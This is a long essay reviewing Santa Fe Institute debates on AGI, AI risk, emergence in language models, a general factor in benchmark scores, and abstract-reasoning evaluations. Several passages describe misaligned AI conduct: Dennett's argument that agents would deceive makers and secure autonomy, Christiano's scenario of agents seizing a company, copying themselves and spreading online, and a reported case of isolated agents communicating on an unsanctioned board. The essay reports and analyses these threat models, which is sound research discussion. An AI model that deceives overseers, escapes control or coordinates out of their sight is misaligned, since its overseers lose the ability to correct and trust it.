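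A leading AI company had just published a list of abilities that includes social cognition and learning, which makes the first step of the SFI argument look too sweeping. But the framework is only a plan. The three profiles in the paper are of invented systems, and the paper says that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Learning and dealing with others are among the abilities that the SFI group thought companies neglected. The paper also acknowledges that creativity may be hard to evaluate objectively, which is close to John Krakauer's point about art and science.

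Even with perfect tests, researchers would still disagree about whether to consider how a system reaches its answers. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure only what a system can do, not how it does it. Mitchell, whose experiments test whether high scores reflect understanding, believes the method matters because a system that gets the right answer by a shortcut may fail when the shortcut stops working.

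### AI at work

Observing AI systems at work is one way to avoid the argument about tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

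These are jobs that OpenAI's researchers wanted done rather than exam questions, so the figures make it hard to argue in general that AI's achievements disappear outside tests. But they support the SFI group's distrust of overall scores, because 46 percent poorly describes an agent that succeeds about four times in five at one kind of work and one time in four at another.

The figures provide little evidence about open-ended work. Researchers chose the tasks, so the figures don't measure how well an agent would decide what to study. John Krakauer's claim still holds, but it now applies to less of scientists' work, because a growing part of that work turns out to consist of tasks.

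### Warnings about AI from 2021

Since the first Foundations of Intelligence workshop, SFI's researchers have disagreed about whether AI is dangerous, which is a separate question from whether it is generally intelligent. Millhouse and colleagues describe three warnings from that meeting.

Dennett advised against building machines that monitor themselves and change their own strategies, although his definition of intelligence might seem to call for them. He argued that artificial agents would have reasons to withhold information, deceive and secure their own autonomy, because these help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are. He recommended that AI systems propose solutions and that people judge them and choose. Because people readily see intentions in anything that acts like an agent, he also wanted designers to avoid making AI seem human and to make its limits plain, so that the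 people judging its solutions would not defer to it.

At the same workshop, James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, showed what such a tool might look like. He had built a model that predicted which material properties scientists would discover next. Its accuracy improved by 100 to 300 percent when he gave it data on who wrote papers with whom as well as the papers' contents. Predicting what scientists are about to find anyway isn't very useful, so Evans then tuned the model to suggest promising hypotheses that people were unlikely to think of, and left it to people to test them.

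Moses worried about AI because human intelligence is already dangerous, even though she didn't expect AI to be radically different from people or vastly more intelligent. Teams of scientists, building on what earlier generations taught them, have improved people's lives and also made weapons that could end those lives. Most of SFI's founders came from the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

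Wolpert thought AI researchers paid too much attention to individual systems. He expected superhuman intelligence to arise among many AI systems interacting on the web, where people might be unable to recognize it from outside. Mitchell asked whether such a community would differ from a human one. Wolpert admitted that it would not differ in kind, but said it could operate much faster. He cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. He also argued that nobody could predict such a community's behavior even in theory, because each program could carry out any computation.

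Wolpert's argument from speed is the better of the two. Ordinary accounting software is written in languages that can express any computation. No general method can predict what every program in such a language will do, but accountants can still predict what their own software will do. If communities of AI systems are harder to predict, the reason must be something more specific about them, such as how fast they act or how they affect each other.

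Mitchell had been less worried. In 2019 she published an essay in the *New York Times* titled "We shouldn't be scared by 'superintelligent A.I.'" Her fifth fallacy is also hard to reconcile with Dennett's warning. He reasoned about what almost any agent would have reason to do, while she doubted that anyone could say much about intelligence without considering a particular agent's goals and limits. Since 2025 she has served on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock.

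### Risk at the 2026 meetings

The 2026 AGI meeting discussed what SFI's account calls existential threats, from near-term ones such as disinformation to "speculative" ones such as AI systems that develop their own desires and goals. This stretches the usual meaning of "existential," because disinformation would threaten humanity's survival only by leading to something much worse. The account also makes the danger from AI systems' goals sound stranger than it needs to. Dennett's warning doesn't require a machine to develop desires, because an agent pursuing a goal its makers gave it can have reasons to deceive them.

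SFI's meetings with companies have dealt more with gradual losses. The Santa Fe Institute's *AI and Multi-scale Human Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 2026 meeting with Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Besides the loss of expertise, the organizers asked what could support human dignity and self-government if intelligence no longer belongs mainly to people. They hoped to identify where new oversight, or even a redistribution of power, might be necessary. Four of the six organizers worked for the two companies, whose own power would presumably be the first considered for redistribution.

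### Symbiogenesis, a third picture

Another working group met on September 17 and 18, 2026, to look for an alternative to treating AI as either master or tool. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, the group asked whether people and AI might combine in a way similar to symbiogenesis, the merging of separate organisms into a new one. Mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants, descend from a cell that another cell took in more than a billion years ago.

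Evans was one of the organizers, along with Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan of Google and Benjamin Bratton of the University of California, San Diego. Google paid part of the cost. Evans, who in 2021 had described AI as an alien intelligence that makes suggestions, now suggested that it "in some sense becomes part of us." The group planned to write a position paper and apply for funding to study "centaur" systems that combine human and machine intelligence.

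The theory behind this comes partly from Agüera y Arcas. Harvard Law School's *What is intelligence* summarizes his view that living things are fundamentally computers and that mergers are central to their evolution. Two entities that depend on each other have to model each other. When they merge, they can compute in parallel, so the merged entity is better at modeling others and harder for others to model. His group's experiments with several learning agents suggest that mutual modeling leads to more cooperation than classical game theory predicts.

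The biology is less reassuring than this suggests, because a merger can be a great success for the new organism while one partner loses nearly all its independence. Human mitochondria retain 37 genes, while their free-living bacterial relatives typically have more than a thousand. The rest disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, and mitochondria can no longer live on their own. Calling the future of people and AI symbiogenesis leaves open which of them would lose its independence, and that is much of what people who fear AI want to know.

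### SFI's views beside Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave a much more urgent warning in three public lectures in Toronto. Christiano invented a widely used method of training AI from human feedback, led AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute and had recently joined OpenAI's board. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursue goals and are in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

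Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). In an interview with Patel (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. The two estimates are compatible, since an AI could be able to seize power and not do it.

Christiano wasn't replying to anyone at SFI, nor were the SFI speakers replying to him, so neither side has made this comparison. Most of the AGI meeting's argument doesn't bear on his, because he defines a takeover without mentioning general intelligence. Even if Vallor is right that the concept is incoherent, AI systems that couldn't write *Middlemarch* could still pursue goals without anyone being able to stop them.

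The doubts raised at the meeting apply more to Christiano's forecast. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data center could still outmatch people in the outside world. Mitchell argued in 2021 that intelligence depends on long experience of acting in the world, and anyone who agrees has a reason to expect such a system to take longer. That reason has weakened as models have learned common sense from data.

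Dennett's and Wolpert's views are closer to Christiano's. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a scenario from Christiano in which a swarm of a company's own agents takes control of the company, copies itself elsewhere and spreads through the internet. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. This looks more like Wolpert's community of interacting systems than a single superintelligent machine.

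The proposed remedies differ more than the fears do. Dennett didn't want people to build such agents at all, and companies have built them anyway. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, so that they could still slow down if something went wrong. His plan is partly meant to restrain people and governments, which Moses considered the source of the danger. In Patel's summary, Christiano gives no current method better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves. People would then choose among a machine's proposals, as Dennett wanted, but they would have to judge proposals for controlling systems more capable than they are.

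## Three studies of language models by SFI researchers

The skeptics at the 2026 AGI meeting distrusted test scores. In three studies of LLMs, SFI researchers tried to look beyond such scores by examining what happens inside a model, how scores on different tests rise and fall together, and whether a model that answers correctly has found the intended rule.

### Why a jump in scores is not emergence

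Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) recount in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that AI researchers in 2022 defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in small language models, present in large ones, and unpredictable from the small models' scores. One example is adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

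Critics replied that some of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a sum's four-digit answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent then correspond to getting about 32, 53 and 95 percent of the digits right. Measured by digits, the models gained about 19 percentage points per doubling in size before the supposed jump and only 11 during it.

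Krakauer and colleagues mention this dispute, but their own objection doesn't depend on it. Even a real jump would not be emergence. An unfinished computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes the last control loop, and then it suddenly works, but its parts haven't reorganized themselves. Emergence doesn't need a jump either. It needs a coarse-graining, and in an LLM that means structures inside the network that explain what the model does without reference to its individual weights. The paper lists five conditions and applies the term when at least some of them hold:

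1. *Scaling.* Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organization that has a simpler description.
2. *Criticality.* The system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organization has a new description.
3. *Compression.* The system forms compact internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. *Novel bases.* It discovers a small internal "alphabet" in which it can encode regularities.
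5. *Generalization.* Abilities it acquired on one task help it with different ones.

LLMs are a hard case for claims of emergence because of where their complexity comes from. In what the paper calls "knowledge-out" systems, simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure, although nobody arranged its atoms for that purpose. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and LLMs, the complexity comes from a rich environment, and learning adjusts each part separately. These systems can also have emergent properties, as when birds that keep their distance, match direction and stay together form a flock that avoids obstacles. But anyone who claims emergence in such a system has to identify both the local mechanism and the global property, because training might have built the ability piece by piece.

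A model's answers alone therefore can't establish emergence. Krakauer and colleagues do accept some evidence from inside networks, most readily unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. As such networks grow, their error on new data can fall, rise and fall again. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of the network's weights changed qualitatively just where the error peaked. Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability.

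Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence for emergence in LLMs provocative but incomplete. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. A later study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics," and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. Another study found that a model's error dropped as it acquired an internal structure for syntax.

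### The calculator and the mathematician

The paper then distinguishes emergent capability from emergent intelligence. An intelligent system uses coarse-grainings to solve a wide range of problems with little effort, which the paper sums up as "less is more." Physicists, for example, applied an inverse-square law to gravity and then, by analogy, to electric charge and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods but can't recognize a similarity between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician is closer to "an analogy-making system" and is usually poor at calculation. The paper argues that LLMs have at best emergent capability.

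They also describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned associations between symbols by trial and error and formed similar patterns of activity in the hippocampus. A person could form the pattern within minutes of hearing an explanation. The authors write that nobody has shown this kind of change in an LLM. LLMs do change their behavior when someone explains a task, but evidence about what the explanation does inside them is missing.

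AI's mathematical results in 2026 severely test the comparison with a calculator. On October 6 OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how far the actual distribution of prime numbers can differ from the expected one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced no new concepts but found hidden connections between old ones. The mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas."

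That is very close to what Krakauer and colleagues say a calculator can't do. They quote Henri Poincaré's remark that mathematics is the art of giving the same name to different things. A proof that connects separate parts of number theory seems a good example.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis suits them better. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had found it with the company's model Claude. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step of a proof, and that it had passed the checks by the next day. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. There was no version for human readers.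 Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

The emergence paper uses the phrase "more with more" for explaining more and more phenomena with more and more separate ideas. The Riemann proof may be an example, but its length is weak evidence of that. Lean requires steps that a mathematician would skip, and a bad translation can make a good argument long. People also write very long proofs. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, fills more than 10,000 journal pages, and nobody takes its length as evidence that the mathematicians who produced it were only calculating.

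Krakauer and colleagues could make a stronger reply: success doesn't show how a model reached its result. This follows from their rule that outward behavior can't establish emergence, but the rule applies equally to their own view of LLMs. They write that there is "little reason" to expect LLMs to be intelligent, because companies have trained them to do well on benchmarks, which is an argument about training. Their direct evidence about mechanism is a 2025 Anthropic study that found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in simple cases. The study examined a much earlier model than the ones that produced these proofs.

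Santa Fe Institute's *Proofs and reasons* says that little is known about what happens in people's minds when they work on a proof. If that is right, nobody can yet say with much confidence that mathematicians work by analogy and language models don't. The external professor Simon DeDeo helped organize an SFI working group on October 13–15, 2026, for mathematicians, cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers to discuss what it means to understand a proof. DeDeo observed that three years earlier, machines were proving theorems from undergraduate textbooks. He hopes the group's three planned meetings will start a new field of research.

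For now, the comparison with a calculator looks wrong for at least one of the 2026 proofs. The paper calls mathematicians intelligent because they can do "more with less." It is harder to judge whether AI can do the same, because there is no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis to compare with Claude's.

David Krakauer has also defended human science on grounds that don't depend on what AI can do. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), published the day before Alpöge's announcement, he and Kempes argued that scientists seek understanding as well as solutions to useful problems. They noted that chess became more popular after computers beat every human player, and that if an alien species arrived knowing everything, people might need generations to learn what it knew. A proof that nobody can read makes this last point less fanciful. But the argument is about what people should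 value, and someone could accept all of it and still think LLMs are intelligent.

### One general factor in AI's scores

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, published in April 2026, David Krakauer analyzed AI models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyze people's scores on mental tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one such test tend to do well on others. A single general factor, g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer looked for a similar factor, G, in the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, released between 2019 and 2025. He had 246 of the 546 possible scores, or 45 percent, although the paper gives the figure as 42 percent.

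His method, principal component analysis, represents each model as a point in a space with one axis for each test, positioned by the model's scores. It finds the line along which the points are most spread out, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. If models that are good at one test are good at all of them, the points lie close to a single line, which captures nearly all the spread. The spread along each line is its eigenvalue.

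Nineteen models had scores on all five tests in Krakauer's main set, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He rescaled each test to have a variance of 1, so the total was 5. The five eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The first line, G, therefore accounts for 4.50/5, or 90 percent, of the variation. The effective number of dimensions is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues:

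5² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 25 / 20.39 ≈ 1.23

It would be 1 if a single factor explained everything and 5 if the tests had nothing in common.

Some of this uniformity arises because later models are better at almost everything. Krakauer controlled for this by removing the time trend and by comparing models released within months of each other.

| Models | Number of models | Number of tests | Variation that G explains |
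|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, without the time trend | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023–March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April–September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 77 percent is the "fall of G" in the title. Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all relied on bigger networks and more data, and then began to specialize. But each group has only seven models, and average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two groups. As models approach the maximum score on a test, the differences between them shrink and chance matters more, which can weaken the correlations even if no company specializes.

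The evidence for a second factor is weaker still. Krakauer shuffled the scores on each test among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real connection between tests, and kept a factor only if its eigenvalue was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffles. G passed easily in every set he tested, but no second factor ever passed. With all 19 models, for example, the second factor's eigenvalue was 0.35, and it needed about 1.48 to pass.

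The last period had too few models for this check. The paper reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for those four models, but that can't be on the same scale as the others, because if G explains 64 percent of a total of 4, only 1.44 is left for everything else.

After Krakauer subtracted G, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, which he took as a sign that models trade one skill for another. Most of this pattern results from the subtraction itself. All five tests count almost equally toward G, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average. The remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five equally weighted tests and equal remaining variances, the average correlation has to be −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics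 with graduate science and school arithmetic with programming, may be more informative.

The paper is more favorable to talk of general intelligence than its title suggests. Krakauer writes that AI models do exhibit it in strictly psychometric terms, but he wants researchers to pay less attention to AGI and more to the number of dimensions that intelligence has. He also objects to testing models without the tools they normally use, which he compares to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

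His concern about tools is valid regardless of G. The correlations have less to do with AGI than he implies, because G measures how similarly models rank on different tests, not how well they perform. If every model got full marks on every test, the scores would not vary and there would be no G.

### Right answers and intended rules

The third study looked at individual answers. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of colored-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88 percent in late 2024, and many people took this as evidence of humanlike reasoning.

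Mitchell's group tested that inference with ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside." In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. The models did every puzzle twice, once from an image and once from text in which the digits 0 to 9 represented colors. The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

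One puzzle involved removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color code number, and remove the first two. The rule fit the examples but gave the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the values that appeared least often and returning the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

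The table shows results for models that could also write and run Python code. People saw only images.

| | Correct grids from text | Correct grids from images | Intended rule from images | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (text for models, images for people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | about 19% |
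| People | not tested | 73.0% | not comparable | about 7% |

On text, o3 did slightly better than people, but its correct answers less often showed that it had found the intended rule. On images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, partly because they had trouble working out the grid's size. Scores can therefore overstate a model's ability at abstraction on text and understate it on images.

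The comparison with people has two weak points. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. In the unlikely case that all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. People also never saw the digits, and might have used numerical shortcuts if they had. The researchers acknowledge this and say they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the digits shows humanlike abstraction.

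A model's stated rule matched the grid in more than 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked, which suggests that the models often used the rules they stated. But the rules were not very stable. When each model attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 percent of cases.

These models are old, and progress on the puzzles has been fast. Only two years earlier, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had reported a large gap between GPT-4 and people. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), including Beger and Yi from SFI, tested newer models in November 2026. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, so that a rule that works on one grid by luck will probably fail on another.

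The best of the eight language models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the grids right, with 83 percent on "center" and 33 percent on "count." Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. That standard is harsh, since a solver who understands every rule but slips on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time. The team chose models that anyone can download so that others could repeat the work, and the results don't show what the strongest commercial models can do.

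Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, had similar representations even when their rules and settings differed. The models grouped puzzles much less by concepts such as "inside and outside." The researchers conclude that models form stable abstractions of operations. This is the kind of internal evidence Krakauer and colleagues asked for, and it counts against the idea that LLMs only collect shortcuts. To call it emergence, Krakauer and colleagues would also want evidence that the models use these representations to reach their answers, which was in doubt for OthelloGPT.

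### How Mitchell would test machine cognition

Mitchell argues that researchers should study AI as psychologists study babies and animals, whose minds they can't assume to be like their own. In an August 2026 interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she described AI as an "alien intelligence" and said that science lacks adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She proposes six principles, which she explains at length in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*:

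1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human traits in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments that could reveal another explanation.
3. Change the test questions to see whether the ability survives.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate what a system is able to do from what it manages to do on a particular test.
6. Study its errors, and publish results that fail to support the hypothesis.

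Her example for the second principle is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official investigation in 1904 found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop.

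In the third study, Mitchell and Martha Lewis altered letter puzzles like those Copycat solved. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on the original puzzles. Mitchell and Lewis rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse.

Such work can be slow. A 2007 experiment suggested that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 other researchers argued that the babies had simply liked seeing the puppet bounce at the top. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. AI companies replace their models long before such a dispute could end. Mitchell complains that people use this speed to dismiss careful negative results. She has a point, because a flawed test remains flawed when researchers use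 it on a new model, but a finding about o3 is weak evidence of what models can do now.

One of her own examples is already dated. She quoted a warning that success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, might not show expert-level mathematical reasoning. The warning was reasonable because contest problems often resemble ones in a model's training data. Proofs of famous open problems are much better evidence. They also pass a version of Pfungst's test. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude couldn't have copied the proof from its training data or picked it up from a questioner. But Alpöge, an expert, worked with the model, and a control experiment would have to separate his contribution from Claude's.
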